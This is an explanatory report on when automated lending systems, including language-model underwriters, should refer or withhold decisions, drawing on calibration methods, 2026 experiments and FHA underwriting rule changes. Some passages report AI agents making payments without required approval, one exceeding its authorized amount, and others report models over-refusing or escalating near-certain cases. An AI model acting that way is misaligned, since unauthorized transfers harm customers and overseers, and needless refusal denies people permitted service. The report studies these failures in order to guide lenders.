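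Calibration fitted on one set of cases may not carry over to new ones. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) had small open language models answer quiz questions and rate their own answers, then converted the ratings into calibrated probabilities and released only answers above a threshold. With a 75% threshold, a conversion fitted on one quiz and applied to another released 29% of answers and scored worse than answering nothing. When the quizzes were swapped, the conversion was too cautious. A lender that calibrates on its existing customers and then advertises to a new group could have the same problem, and might not discover it for a year.

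Calibration also takes a lot of data. For one of Moon's models, the filter did no better than answering nothing when calibrated on 100 graded answers, but it did better with 200. Lenders need more because defaults are rare. Among 200 loans correctly rated at a 6% risk of default, about 12 should default, but the number could plausibly be 6 or 18 by chance.

### Selective classification

Selective classification keeps the model unchanged and adds a second function that decides when to use its answer. The simplest version withholds the answer when the estimated probability is near 50%. On the GiveMe data, this made the model worse at ranking the remaining borrowers. Pugnana and Ruggieri instead choose which answers to withhold to raise AUC, a measure of how well the model ranks borrowers.

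AUC is the share of pairs, each made up of one defaulter and one good borrower, in which the model rates the defaulter as riskier. Suppose AUC is 0.80, and the model rates one defaulter as riskier than only 60% of good borrowers. Leaving that defaulter out raises AUC. So does leaving out a good borrower whom the model rates as safer than only 60% of defaulters. Nobody knows in advance who will default, so the algorithm, AUCROSS, looks for scores at which an applicant would lower AUC whether or not they default.

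To find the cases to refuse, the system splits the past loans into parts and scores each part with a model trained on the others. It then centres a band of scores on the middle of the range it finds and widens the band until it contains the share of cases the lender wants to withhold.

This table shows how AUC on the decided cases changed when the target share of cases decided fell from 99% to 75%:

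| Dataset | Share who default | Confidence rule | AUCROSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LendingClub (US loans) | 22.5% | 0.984 → 0.990 | 0.983 → 0.992 |
| UCICredit (Taiwanese credit cards) | 22.1% | 0.772 → 0.695 | 0.772 → 0.809 |
| CSDS1 (loans) | 14.4% | 0.675 → 0.613 | 0.686 → 0.706 |
| CSDS2 (loans) | 1.8% | 0.585 → 0.536 | 0.616 → 0.635 |
| CSDS3 (loans) | 25.3% | 0.850 → 0.858 | 0.851 → 0.887 |

AUCROSS improved the ranking on all five datasets, while the confidence rule made it worse on three. On the credit data, AUCROSS scored within 0.008 of the best band possible with hindsight.

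The LendingClub figures are suspiciously good for a forecast of default, and the data may include information recorded after the loans were made. The researchers set the band on older loans to withhold 25% of cases, but it withheld only 11.4% when they tested it on newer ones. A neural-network method in the same comparison withheld about 93% regardless of the target. A lender that had hired enough reviewers for a quarter of its applicants would have had far too many with the band and far too few with the neural network.

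AUCROSS still withholds a range of scores, so it treats the bus driver like anyone else rated at 3%. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, use more of the applicant's data. They rank cases by a likelihood ratio, which is how common such a case is among the model's correct predictions divided by how common it is among its wrong ones. Under the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical theorem, this ranking lets through the fewest wrong predictions for any given share of correct predictions withheld.

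If the model is calibrated, its ordinary confidence gives this ranking. If it isn't, the system can estimate the ratio by measuring how far the applicant's data are from the nearest cases the model got right and from the nearest it got wrong. An applicant at a distance of 2 from the nearest correct cases and 1 from the nearest incorrect ones is more like the cases the model got wrong, so the system would withhold a decision.

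This approach beat existing methods on images and text, including when the style of the inputs changed, such as from photographs to paintings. Selective labels make it harder to use in lending. The ratio can also miss the fisherman. An applicant at distances of 10 and 11 gets the same ratio as one at 1 and 1.1, although the first is unlike any of the lender's past borrowers. To identify him, the lender should also flag anyone unusually far from all of them.

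### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past cases to limit how often a system makes a particular error. It gives the set of outcomes it can't rule out, rather than a single forecast. The lender approves if only repayment remains in the set, denies if only default remains, and refers the case if both do.

One version works like this (the figures are invented):

1. The lender sets aside past loans that it didn't use to train the model, of which 99 defaulted and 999 were repaid.
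2. It sorts the 99 defaulters by estimated risk and finds the tenth lowest, say 5%. It rules out default for applicants rated below that.
3. It sorts the 999 good borrowers in the same way and finds the hundredth highest, say 22%. It rules out repayment for applicants rated above that.

Every applicant between 5% and 22% goes to review. A future defaulter from the same population as the 99 is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so his chance of being among the lowest ten, and therefore approved automatically, is 10%. This holds even if the model is poor or miscalibrated. A poor model mainly widens the band and sends more applicants to review.

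The guarantee limits the share of defaulters whom the system approves, not the share of approved borrowers who default. If 120 of 1,000 applicants would default, the system will approve about 12 of them, or 10%, on average. Those 12 are 3% of its approvals if it approves 400 people, but 20% if it approves only 60.

The guarantee also holds only on average across defaulters. If one defaulter in seven is self-employed, the system could approve 40% of self-employed defaulters and 5% of the others and still average 10%. A simpler guarantee, that the set contains the right outcome for 90% of all applicants, is nearly useless when 8% of them default, because a system could meet it by ruling out default for everyone.

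The guarantee also doesn't cover people unlike those in the set-aside loans. The lender approved all of those borrowers, so their loans provide little information about the kinds of applicants it used to deny. The fisherman at 4% and the bus driver at 3% are both below the lower cutoff, so the system approves them.

### Agreement between models

A lender can also train its scorecard 20 times, each time on a different random sample of past loans. The 20 estimates for the woman might run from 10% to 14%, because every sample contains many borrowers like her. The fisherman's might run from 2% to 19%, because each sample contains only a few people with seasonal pay, and those people differ from sample to sample. The lender can refer him because of that spread, even if his average estimate is low. But if the data contain no seasonal workers at all, all 20 versions may give the same wrong estimate.

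Comparing different types of model can reveal errors that a single type repeats when it is retrained. Chen, Ye and Ye (2022), in *Interpretable Selective Learning in Credit Risk*, compare a logistic regression with a neural network. They mark the past cases where the two disagreed and the neural network was right, then train a second network to recognise similar applicants. Those applicants go to the first neural network rather than to a person.

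Logistic regression was adequate for most applicants, but it notably underestimated the risk of the rest. One likely reason is that a first missed payment on a perfect record raises risk sharply and later ones raise it less, whereas the model's simple weighted sum adds the same amount each time.

Kalai and colleagues tested a similar check on language models. They had four leading models answer 4,326 factual questions twice and withheld the answer if the model classified its two responses as inconsistent. All four gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones.

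### Checklists of required evidence

The most direct way to identify a case like the bus driver's is a checklist. For each lending rule, the lender lists the facts the rule needs and the documents that prove them. If a document is missing, the software tries the lowest and highest plausible values for the fact. If both values lead to the same decision, the software continues. Otherwise, it withholds the decision and requests the document.

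Suppose the bus driver's rent and debt payments would total $1,200 a month. Under the 40% rule, she needs a monthly income of $3,000. If she could plausibly earn anything from $2,400 to $4,000, the software must ask for the payslip. If her payments were only $800, she would need $2,000, and any income in the range would be enough. The lender has to justify the bottom of the range, though, because setting it too high could again lead to unsupported approvals.

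*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) offers some evidence that a language model can follow a rule of this kind. In a test of 100 questions with no supporting material, GPT-4o-mini answered every question by default. A separate gate that checked for evidence blocked 98% of its answers, and simply instructing the model to abstain led it to decline all 100 questions.

A system that refused everything would also have earned a perfect score on that test, so a more varied set of 50 questions is more informative. On those, the gate and the instruction together gave the correct response, whether an answer or an abstention, 96–98% of the time across three models. A checklist for loans is also hard to write because someone must think of every necessary fact beforehand. The fisherman's application may include everything on the list and still lack a fact that nobody thought to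 require.

### Do language models act on their own doubts?

A lender might tell a language model how much a mistake costs and rely on it to refuse when it is unsure. Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested this in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (January 2026), using a framework called RiskEval. They tested ten models: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, GPT-4.1-mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3n, Qwen3-Next-Thinking and two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2.

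Under the penalised scoring described earlier, each model could either abstain or answer a question and state its confidence. The stated penalty for a wrong answer went up to 100 points. A model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident when the penalty is 10, and at least 99% confident when the penalty is 100.

The models almost never abstained, however large the penalty for a wrong answer. Their stated confidence didn't change with the penalty, which is reasonable, since a penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged only 51%, but its decisions to answer or abstain matched what that confidence implied just 19% of the time. For the other models, the match rate ranged from 12% to 62%. Telling the models to use their confidence made almost no difference.

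Wang and colleagues then took each model's stated confidence and applied the right threshold to it outside the model. This improved every model's score on the hard exam, but all ten still scored below zero at high penalties because they were too overconfident. Gemini 2.5 Flash's stated confidence averaged 85% and was typically about 73 percentage points away from its actual accuracy.

Confidence does affect abstention in other settings. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with an option to abstain. It tended to abstain on questions where its confidence had been low in the first round, and was equally likely to abstain or answer at about 77% confidence. In Gemma 3, they reduced the abstention rate from 66.5% to 7.0% by altering the internal activity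 associated with confidence.

GPT-4o became more cautious when the prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one. Its wrong answers fell from 363 to 134, but its right answers also fell, from 637 to 300.

These results are compatible if a model's confidence influences its choice but the stated penalty doesn't reliably set the threshold. Newer tests mostly support this explanation. In the quiz by Kalai and colleagues, leading models responded to the penalty, but too weakly. In November, Moon told 12 versions of four small open models the probability that their answer was right, and they still barely responded to the threshold.

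Penalizing wrong answers during training can teach a model to abstain indiscriminately. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a small model trained on arithmetic problems with a penalty of about 0.6 for wrong answers abstained on 1–3% of them. With a penalty of about 9, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had previously solved in all eight attempts. A lender that trained its system this way could turn one that approves too easily into one that refers every applicant.

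None of these tests included the leading models of late 2026, which may follow penalties better. For now, the safer design is to have the language model report its evidence and let ordinary software apply the threshold to probabilities calibrated on the lender's own cases.

### The effect of answer format

The wording of a prompt can affect how often a model abstains more than the stakes it describes. With a stated threshold of 75%, Moon's 12 model versions abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average to 91%. But with this line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point.

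Training didn't remove this sensitivity. Moon trained one model to follow stated thresholds, and at a threshold of 75% it answered only 1% of questions. When the prompt also asked for a reply of only a few words, the model answered more than 90%.

Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, found a related effect in 16 open models, which refused more when the prompt didn't force an answer. The researchers asked the models to judge whether one sentence followed from another, or how polite or offensive a text was. Some prompts left the form of the answer open, others demanded only a label, and the strictest said that the model must pick one. With open prompts about offensiveness, Llama 2 13B refused 74% of the time and Qwen1.5-32B 52%.

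These tasks were not loans, and the refusals came mostly from unnecessary caution about sensitive subjects, not from missing evidence. Several newer models hardly refused, and prompt wording mattered less overall than the choice of model or task. Still, a lender should treat a change to the prompt like a change to a cutoff, because an edit meant only to tidy the output could turn referrals into approvals for the same applicants.

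### Cases that look safe

All these methods can miss a shift in the economy. If unemployment doubles, this year's applications may look just like last year's while more of the borrowers default. Retrained models still give similar estimates because they were all trained on the earlier loans, and the conformal guarantee no longer holds. A lender that expects a recession can adjust its estimates by hand, but it has to guess the size of the adjustment until borrowers start missing payments. Doubling everyone's odds of default, for example, would raise a 5% risk to 9.5% and move that applicant into the original referral band.

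Confident errors are hard to catch for a similar reason. If the credit bureau adds a stranger's good accounts to a bad borrower's file, his estimated risk of default might fall to 2%. His file is then complete and looks like those of thousands of safe borrowers.

A checklist of required documents can catch a missing payslip but not a convincing forgery. A better estimate of uncertainty from the same file won't expose the forgery either, so the lender has to check the income with the employer or the bank.

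A lender can look for both kinds of error by independently checking a random sample of the applications its system approved with confidence. If 1% of 10,000 automatic approvals were based on forged payslips, a check of 300 should find about three, though it has a 5% chance of finding none.

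## What experiments with language-model underwriters found

A language model can detect that a payslip is missing from a loan file, even if the lending system has no field for payslips. Several experiments from 2026 tested whether models withhold a decision when they should. The most direct test was in business insurance, where underwriters, like lenders, have to accept, reject or refer each applicant.

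### Refusing when a fact is missing

Richardson and colleagues had a language model write a 143-page underwriting guide covering 127 types of small business. For each type, they created five applications, one for each row of the table below. Human reviewers then checked all 635 applications and their correct answers. The correct answer was acceptance for 127 applications, rejection for 345 and referral for 163.

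Three systems judged every application, and all of them could refer:

- **A single model** received the application and some fixed text from the guide, and answered in one step.
- **A model with document retrieval** also answered in one step, but software first searched the guide for passages about that type of business.
- **A staged workflow** began by sorting the application into accept, reject or unclear. If it was unclear, a second step named what was missing and searched the guide or outside records for it. Another step combined facts where necessary, for example by working out that half of a 12,000-square-foot shop is 6,000 square feet. If the decisive fact was still missing, the workflow referred the case.

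With GPT-5.2 as the underlying model, they gave the correct answer this often:

| Application | Single model | With retrieval | Staged workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.9% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Openly breaks one rule | 84.3% | 83.5% | 81.9% |
| Requires combining facts | 70.1% | 66.1% | 78.0% |
| Missing a fact that outside records contain | 80.3% | 85.8% | 88.2% |
| Missing a fact that no source contains | 56.7% | 53.5% | 84.3% |
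| All 635 | 77.6% | 76.9% | 86.5% |

On the 127 applications missing a fact that couldn't be obtained, the single model decided 55 that it should have referred, the model with retrieval decided 59, and the staged workflow decided 20. All three systems could refer applications, so having that option wasn't enough to prevent these errors. Access to the rules didn't help either. The model with retrieval could find the limit on grocery space, but nothing made it check whether it had the size of the shop.

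The staged workflow also accepted every clean application, while the single model got four wrong and the model with retrieval got six. Refusing more often therefore didn't make the workflow miss good customers here, probably because it checked for missing facts and clean applications weren't missing any.

The workflow mattered more to accuracy than the model did. With the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, the workflow was right 85.1% of the time, compared with 77.6% for GPT-5.2 on its own. It took 4.7 seconds per application instead of 1.6, a negligible difference compared with the wait for a human underwriter.

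It is less clear which part of the workflow helped, because the experiment didn't test the added outside records, extra searches and completeness check separately. The software also referred any application when it couldn't parse the model's reply, so a few correct referrals may have been accidental.

The paper doesn't report how many of the unsupported decisions were acceptances. If the single model's 55 unsupported decisions were all rejections, it made no hallucinated approvals on those applications, and its errors could only have made the insurer lose customers.

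The test also can't measure missed approvals among incomplete applications. Acceptance is the correct answer for 127 applications, which matches the number of clean applications and implies that no application with a missing fact should be accepted. A system could therefore reject every incomplete application without turning away a good customer. This may be how the single model scored 80.3% on applications whose missing fact was in outside records that it couldn't search.

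### Deciding when a source doesn't answer

Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, reports CACE-Bench, a larger simulation of silent decisions. Each of its 23,000 invented cases passes through a credit pipeline in one of seven Latin American jurisdictions. The pipeline needs several kinds of evidence from outside providers. If any provider needed for a compliance check fails to respond, the pipeline should escalate the case to a person.

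This happened in 3,582 cases, or 15.6%. A pipeline that ignored whether its sources had answered silently decided 55.1% of them, or about 1,970. With a checking layer, the share fell to 6.5%, or about 230. Repeating the simulation with other random seeds gave similar figures.

Akhtyamov's simulation used no language model. Akhtyamov assumed that the checker would detect each error with probability 0.85 and correct a detected error with probability 0.92, which means it would correct about 78% of errors. The simulation's other errors fell by almost exactly that much. Wrongly flagged cases fell from 22.5% to 5.0% of those that deserved clearance, and missed flags fell from 15.3% to 3.5% of those that deserved a flag. The results therefore provide very little evidence about how well a real checker would work.

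The measure is still useful because a lender that records which sources responded can calculate its silent-decision rate the same day, without waiting to see who repays.

### Agents that rarely escalate

Language models don't necessarily ask for help on difficult cases. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) tested an agent based on Llama 3.3 70B on 60 synthetic mobile-money transactions, half of them fraudulent. A conventional classifier had scored each transaction between 0.2 and 0.8, so they are comparable to loan applicants in a referral band. The agent could look up the transaction, the classifier's score and main reasons, links between accounts, and similar past cases. It then had to answer "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate".

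The agent was wrong 21 times and never escalated. Treating every transaction with a score of 0.5 or higher as fraud would have produced 17 errors. The agent departed from that cutoff eight times, always to clear a transaction, and six of the eight were fraud. With so few cases, the difference in errors could be chance.

In one case, the agent called the classifier's score of 0.677 "the strongest piece of evidence" for its verdict. It then cleared the transaction, which was fraudulent, because the most similar past example was legitimate. The agent's explanations were often coherent even when it replaced a right answer with a wrong one, so a well-written memo doesn't show a lender that the decision is sound. Models' reasons for mortgage denials also matched lenders' reasons poorly in *Hidden in the Reasons*.

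After seeing the results, Sharma wrote a rule that escalates a case when the agent contradicts a fairly confident classifier score. It escalated two cases, both agent errors, and missed the other 19 errors. Even this result may overstate how well the rule works, because Sharma developed and tested it on the same 60 cases. In 15 of the 21 errors, the agent and the cutoff gave the same wrong answer, so no rule based on their disagreement could have caught them.

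Other models escalate too many decisions to people. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested eight models on several kinds of decision, including real applications to the LendingClub platform. They drew the applications from a pool of 20,000, half of which the platform had accepted. Each model predicted the platform's decision, with a hint about how often predictions for similar applicants were right. It then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate the application.

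Across all kinds of decision, GPT-5-mini was about equally likely to act or escalate when the hint gave an accuracy of 53%. For GPT-5-nano, the figure was 91%, and Llama 3.3 70B tended to escalate even near-certain predictions. Larger models weren't consistently more or less cautious. Switching models could therefore sharply lengthen or shorten a lender's referral queue, even if its rules stayed the same.

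Stating the cost of errors and allowing longer reasoning can correct some of this. If a wrong decision costs four times as much as escalating, a model should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. Telling Qwen3.5-9B the cost barely helped, raising its share of correct choices from 62.0% to 63.9%. Also letting it reason at length raised the share to 78.8%. The same two changes raised GPT-5-mini's share from 64.7% to 87.1%. Models responded much less to stated penalties in the RiskEval quiz, but they had to estimate their own accuracy, which the prompt supplied here.

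DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also trained Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy from the hint, calculate the expected cost and choose accordingly. It then made almost no mistakes, even on a kind of decision it had not been trained on. But when they removed the hint, the model invented an accuracy, typically between 75% and 85%, and used that number, with correct arithmetic, to decide whether to refuse. Only 48–68% of its choices were then right with the fourfold cost.

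A decision on a loan application counted as correct if it matched LendingClub's past decision, so a model that approved a good borrower whom the platform had rejected would have been marked wrong.

### Treating a statement as evidence

A language model can also accept an applicant's own statement in place of evidence missing from the verified file. In *The Follow-Up Effect*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested language models that review requests against written criteria, in retail and insurance claims, university administration and retail banking. In 130 of the requests, the verified record lacked one required item, so the correct answer was denial. The researchers told the models in the prompt that anything the customer wrote was unverified.

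Some models still approved ineligible requests based on what the customer said, an error called a hallucinated approval. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with its reasoning mode off, approved 14.4% of the ineligible requests even when the customer's note contained nothing relevant.

GPT-6.1-Sol approved none of them in any condition the researchers tested it in. This is a good result, but it is partly due to the design, because the researchers had screened the cases with GPT-6.1-Sol and another model and kept only those that both labelled correctly.

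Some setups also turned down eligible requests. When the researchers added the missing item to the verified record, approval rates ranged from 86.2% to 100%, so the most cautious setup turned down about one eligible request in seven. A stronger warning about unverified statements reduced wrong approvals for most models, but it also made Claude Haiku 5.5 less likely to approve requests that the verified record fully supported.

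An agent that can move money must do more than judge evidence well. In *Bank-World*, Rupawalla (2026) had four recent models attempt each of 50 simulated banking tasks eight times, with 13 of the tasks mainly about credit. The models fully completed 34% to 55% of their attempts, depending on the model and whether the task involved a simulated colleague.

Nine of the tasks required the agent to get approval before making certain payments. Among attempts in which the agent made a payment, Gemini 4 Argon acted without prior approval in 12 of 64, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11 of 61, GPT-6.1-Sol in 8 of 63 and Grok 4.7 in none of 67. In one attempt, Gemini read that its revised request was still pending, then transferred $51,800 although it was authorized to transfer only $43,650.

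GPT-6.1-Sol's perfect record in the review test therefore did not guarantee that it would wait for permission elsewhere. A lender can have the payment software block any transfer without a recorded approval, so that it doesn't have to rely on the model to wait.

That block wouldn't catch a miscalculation. One credit task required the agent to check how much a borrower could still draw for supplier payments, and all 32 attempts failed it. In the attempt Rupawalla traced, the agent had read how much the borrower already owed but left it out of the calculation. A checklist of required evidence would have missed this error too, because the amount owed was in the file and the agent had read it.

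### Predicting who will repay

Early language models were poor at estimating default risk, which is a different task from checking a file. In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) gave ten open models loan records from Ghana, Germany and the United States. With the data in the default format and no worked examples in the prompt, none of the models beat a basic logistic regression. The models often approved everyone or denied everyone. Including up to eight examples improved their scores by 4.9% to 59.6%, depending on the setup.

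Azime and colleagues report a weighted F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each outcome and then averages the two results by how common each outcome is. They don't report false approvals or the recall of good borrowers, and the score can't replace either measure. If half the applicants are good borrowers, a model that approves everyone and a model that denies everyone both score 0.33, even though recall of good borrowers is 100% for the first and zero for the second.

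A model that gives everyone the same answer also appears perfectly fair, because it shows no gap between men and women. Llama-3-8B showed no such gap on any of the three datasets.

*When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?* (2026) tested a newer approach on 2,000 clients, of whom 22.1% defaulted. Working directly from the client data, the language model flagged 47.3% of the defaulters, and 52.5% of the clients it flagged defaulted. A lender that denied everyone the model flagged would have approved about 1,370 of the 1,558 good borrowers, a recall of 88%, along with about 233 clients who defaulted.

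The published scores for a random forest, a conventional model that combines many decision trees, imply that it would have denied roughly 75 good borrowers, compared with the language model's 189, but approved about 45 more defaulters. At the earlier gain of $1,000 per repaid loan and loss of $6,000 per default, the language model's decisions are more profitable, because avoiding 45 defaults saves $270,000, while denying another 115 or so good borrowers forgoes about $115,000.

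The forest still ranked clients by risk more accurately, so a lender could probably do even better by keeping the forest and setting a stricter cutoff. The most promising result came from a hybrid of the two, which ranked clients about as well as the forest and still caught many defaulters.

### Reading real loan files

Voboril's test of a policy checker at Erste Bank is the closest to everyday lending. The checker used Claude Opus 4.8 to review 11 real corporate loan applications. Bank staff had found 13 policy exceptions in them, and the checker marked 11 of these. It also found exceptions that nobody had marked, including missing collateral.

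The model missed two exceptions. It marked one rule as satisfied because the application had already declared the exception. The other miss is more worrying because the file listed conditions attached to an earlier loan, and the model couldn't determine whether they applied to the new one. It didn't flag the rule, even though it could have withheld a verdict.

All 11 applications had known exceptions, so the test can't show how often the checker would delay a good borrower by wrongly flagging a clean application.

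Before a model can check a rule, it has to read the documents correctly. For *MortarBench*, Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) adapted 47 questions that users had asked a working mortgage chatbot. They wrote 188 test cases around synthetic bank statements modelled on 300 real ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall F1 score, at 80.8%.

When a question asked for a list of transactions, such as unusually large deposits, Gemini included at least one wrong transaction 36.7% of the time but never left out a correct one. In a question about wages, wrongly included transactions could overstate an applicant's income.

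Toles and colleagues then had the model rate its confidence in each transaction from 1 to 5 and dropped every transaction rated below 5. The share of lists with a wrong transaction fell to 29.3%, while the share with an omission rose from zero to 3.3%. F1 rose to 83.6%. The same filter made DeepSeek V4 Pro less accurate, so a lender would have to test the filter on its own model.

Asking the model again with different documents would not expose most of these errors. Gemini was 10.7 times as likely to get a second version of a question wrong if it had got the first version wrong as if it had got it right. It seems to have made the same mistakes consistently; for example, it treated every wire transfer as international. Giving the models Fannie Mae's guide didn't improve their accuracy and sometimes reduced it.

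Needless questions are a problem too. *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* tested 13 models on 300 simulated tasks and counted how often they asked the underwriter something the underwriter couldn't answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 1.61 such questions per task and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.15, though their accuracy was fairly similar, at 72.7% and 77.3% respectively. For a lender, each such question could mean another message to the applicant and a few more days of waiting.

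### From test cases to lending

The tests that reward referral give the model full marks once it refers a case and follow the case no further, so they don't count the cost of review or the applicants lost during the wait.

The tests also include many more incomplete files than some lenders would see. In Richardson and colleagues' tests, one in five applications lacked a fact that no source could supply. Suppose a lender requires a payslip with each application, so only 2% of its files have this problem. For every 1,000 applications, the staged workflow would prevent five or six of the unsupported decisions that a single model would make. If it also needlessly referred 1% of the other 980, it would create about ten extra reviews. At $50 each, that is roughly $90 for each unsupported decision avoided, not counting the cost of reviewing the incomplete files.

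Some tests don't let models refuse to decide. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) asked models to approve or deny invented loan applications and choose an interest-rate tier. In one condition, a model could request another piece of information, but it received nothing and still had to decide. This design suits the test's purpose of comparing how models treat applicants with different names. A lender shouldn't use it to judge whether a model can recognise an incomplete file, because a model that correctly asks for a missing payslip still has to decide without it.

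None of these experiments measured both whether a model refused to decide at the right time and whether the borrowers repaid. A lender could measure both on its own past loans. It would remove a decisive document from some of the files, let the model approve, deny or refer, and have its underwriters finish the referred cases without knowing whether the borrowers had repaid. The lender could then count the hallucinated approvals, the false approvals and the good borrowers lost at each stage. But the test would cover only people whom the lender had approved.

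## What happened when deployed lenders changed how many borderline cases people review

The tests of language models did not track whether borrowers repaid their loans. Mortgages insured by the US Federal Housing Administration (FHA) provide a longer record, because the agency has changed its rule on human review of one risky group of borrowers three times. It required a human underwriter in 2013, let software approve many of these borrowers in 2016, and returned some of them to human review in 2019. The 2016 change is the most useful because researchers could count the extra loans and the borrowers who fell behind on them.

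### Three changes to one rule

From April 1, 2013, HUD required a human underwriter for borrowers who had both a credit score below 620 and debt payments above 43% of their income. Lenders had to refer these loans to an underwriter even if TOTAL, the FHA's statistical model, accepted them. Borrowers who met only one of the two conditions could still get an automatic approval.

The rule mattered little at first because lenders made very few FHA loans to people with credit scores below 620. Gao, Yi and Zhang (2024), in *Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets*, suggest that the FHA's way of evaluating lenders had discouraged these loans. The agency added a measure in August 2015 that made such lending more practical. It then withdrew the review requirement effective August 22, 2016, according to Mondaq's *HUD Updates FHA TOTAL Mortgage Scorecard*.

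TOTAL itself stayed the same. A borrower with a credit score of 600 and a debt-to-income ratio of 48% whom TOTAL rated acceptable needed an underwriter's review in July 2016 but not in September.

In March 2019, the FHA announced that TOTAL would again refer "certain mortgages" to human underwriters (FHA, 2019). It reported that more than 13% of its newest loans went to borrowers with credit scores below 620, and that almost a quarter of its 2018 home-purchase loans had debt-to-income ratios above 50%. It said dropping the 2013 rule had contributed to the increase in risky loans. The announcement didn't give the new criteria for referral.

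| From | Borrowers below 620 and above 43% |
|---|---|
| April 2013 | A person must underwrite every loan |
| August 2016 | Software may approve the loan |
| March 2019 | Software may approve some loans and refers others, under criteria the FHA didn't announce |

The 2019 arrangement appears to be still in force. HUD's current description of TOTAL mentions no cutoff at a credit score of 620 or a debt-to-income ratio of 43%, and at least one lender's 2026 rules allow software to approve borrowers in this group.

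### What an underwriter could approve

A referral didn't give the underwriter a free hand. Until 2013, the FHA had set no upper limit on the debt ratios an underwriter could accept, and it didn't specify how many strengths elsewhere in the file would justify a high one. HUD's *Federal Housing Administration (FHA) Risk Management Initiatives* (2013) introduced limits:

| Credit score | Housing payment, share of income | All debt payments, share of income | What the borrower needs |
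|---|---|---|---|
| Below 580, or no score | 31% | 43% | Standard requirements |
| 580 or above | 37% | 47% | One compensating factor |
| 580 or above | 40% | 50% | Two compensating factors |

A compensating factor is a documented strength, such as enough savings to cover three months of mortgage payments. Every borrower also needed enough savings to cover at least one monthly payment, and the limits were slightly higher for energy-efficient homes.

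Under these limits, an underwriter could approve a borrower with good savings, a score of 600 and a ratio of 46%. But if the ratio was 54% or the score was 570, the underwriter generally had to say no. The 2016 change removed both the mandatory review and the limits on what reviewers could approve, so its effects can't all be attributed to human judgment.

HUD knew that tighter limits would lose it some profitable loans. It estimated that the limits would affect about 18,000 loans a year. Using a 7% discount rate, it expected to gain $35 million a year if every borrower met the new limits, gain $16 million if a tenth were shut out, and lose $3 million if a fifth were. Shutting out all of them would have cost $156 million, or about $8,700 per loan, so HUD evidently expected the average manually underwritten loan to make money.

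### Counting the extra loans

Gao and colleagues used records of nearly all FHA-insured loans from Ginnie Mae, the government company that guarantees bonds backed by these loans. They added borrowers' income and race from federal mortgage data and compared home-purchase loans from the year before August 2016 with those from the year after.

Before the change, 8–9% of loans to borrowers with scores below 620 had debt ratios above 43%. The share rose to 23% within two months and to nearly 37% after five. The share didn't jump among borrowers with scores above 620, whom the old rule had never covered.

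That doesn't tell us how many people got a mortgage who otherwise wouldn't have. Some of them would have bought a cheaper house and kept their payments just under 43% to avoid the review. A threshold like this produces an excess of loans just below it, which economists call bunching. If the threshold is removed, the drop in that excess shows roughly how many borrowers moved above it, and any further increase above it consists of new loans.

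Gao and colleagues estimated what would have happened under the old rule by starting with the pattern of debt ratios among low-score borrowers in the year before. They then adjusted it for changes among high-score borrowers over the same period. Since there are many more high-score borrowers, they scaled both groups by the number of loans with ratios of 35% or less, which the rule change didn't seem to affect.

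Scaled to 1,000 loans, the result looks like this. (The "old rule" column is invented, but the differences match the study's estimates.)

| Debt payments, share of income | Under the old rule | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 35% | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| 36–43% | 500 | 414 | −86 |
| Above 43% | 100 | 289 | +189 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,103 | +103 |

The 103 extra loans are the study's main result, a 10.3% expansion of credit to borrowers with scores below 620. At least another 86 borrowers would have had a mortgage anyway but ended up with debt-to-income ratios above 43%. Not all of them necessarily took on more debt. Under the old rule, a borrower at 44% had a good reason to document a bonus to lower the ratio, but no longer had that reason after the rule changed in 2016.

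The estimate assumes that, without the change, low-score borrowers would have followed the same trend as high-score ones. Gao and colleagues checked this by pretending that the rule had changed in August 2015, and they found no significant effect.

Nancy Wallace (2024), who discussed the paper at a Philadelphia Federal Reserve conference, called its measurement credible but doubted that it had fully separated the effect of the FHA's change from other changes at the time. Federal rules on borrowers' ability to repay had unsettled lenders for years, and nonbank lenders were taking over much of the market. These trends could affect the size of the estimate, but they are a poor explanation for the jump, which began right after the FHA's change and appeared only in the group the rule had covered.

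Lenders also changed their decisions. In a later version of the paper, Gao and colleagues report that denial rates for the affected applicants fell even within individual lenders. Lenders already in this market made 81% of the loans to the affected group after the change, so newcomers explain only a small part of the growth.

### How the extra borrowers did

A 10.3% expansion achieves little if the new borrowers can't repay their loans. Gao and colleagues counted a loan as delinquent if the borrower fell 90 days behind within two years. By that measure, 5.9% of all the loans were delinquent, compared with about 12% of loans to borrowers with scores below 620 and 14% of loans to those who also had ratios above 43%.

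They then tested whether delinquency rose more among low-score borrowers than among high-score borrowers after August 2016, comparing loans with similar scores and debt ratios. They found no significant difference, either above or below the 43% line. The result was the same for milder lateness of 30 or 60 days, and when they followed the loans for three or four years.

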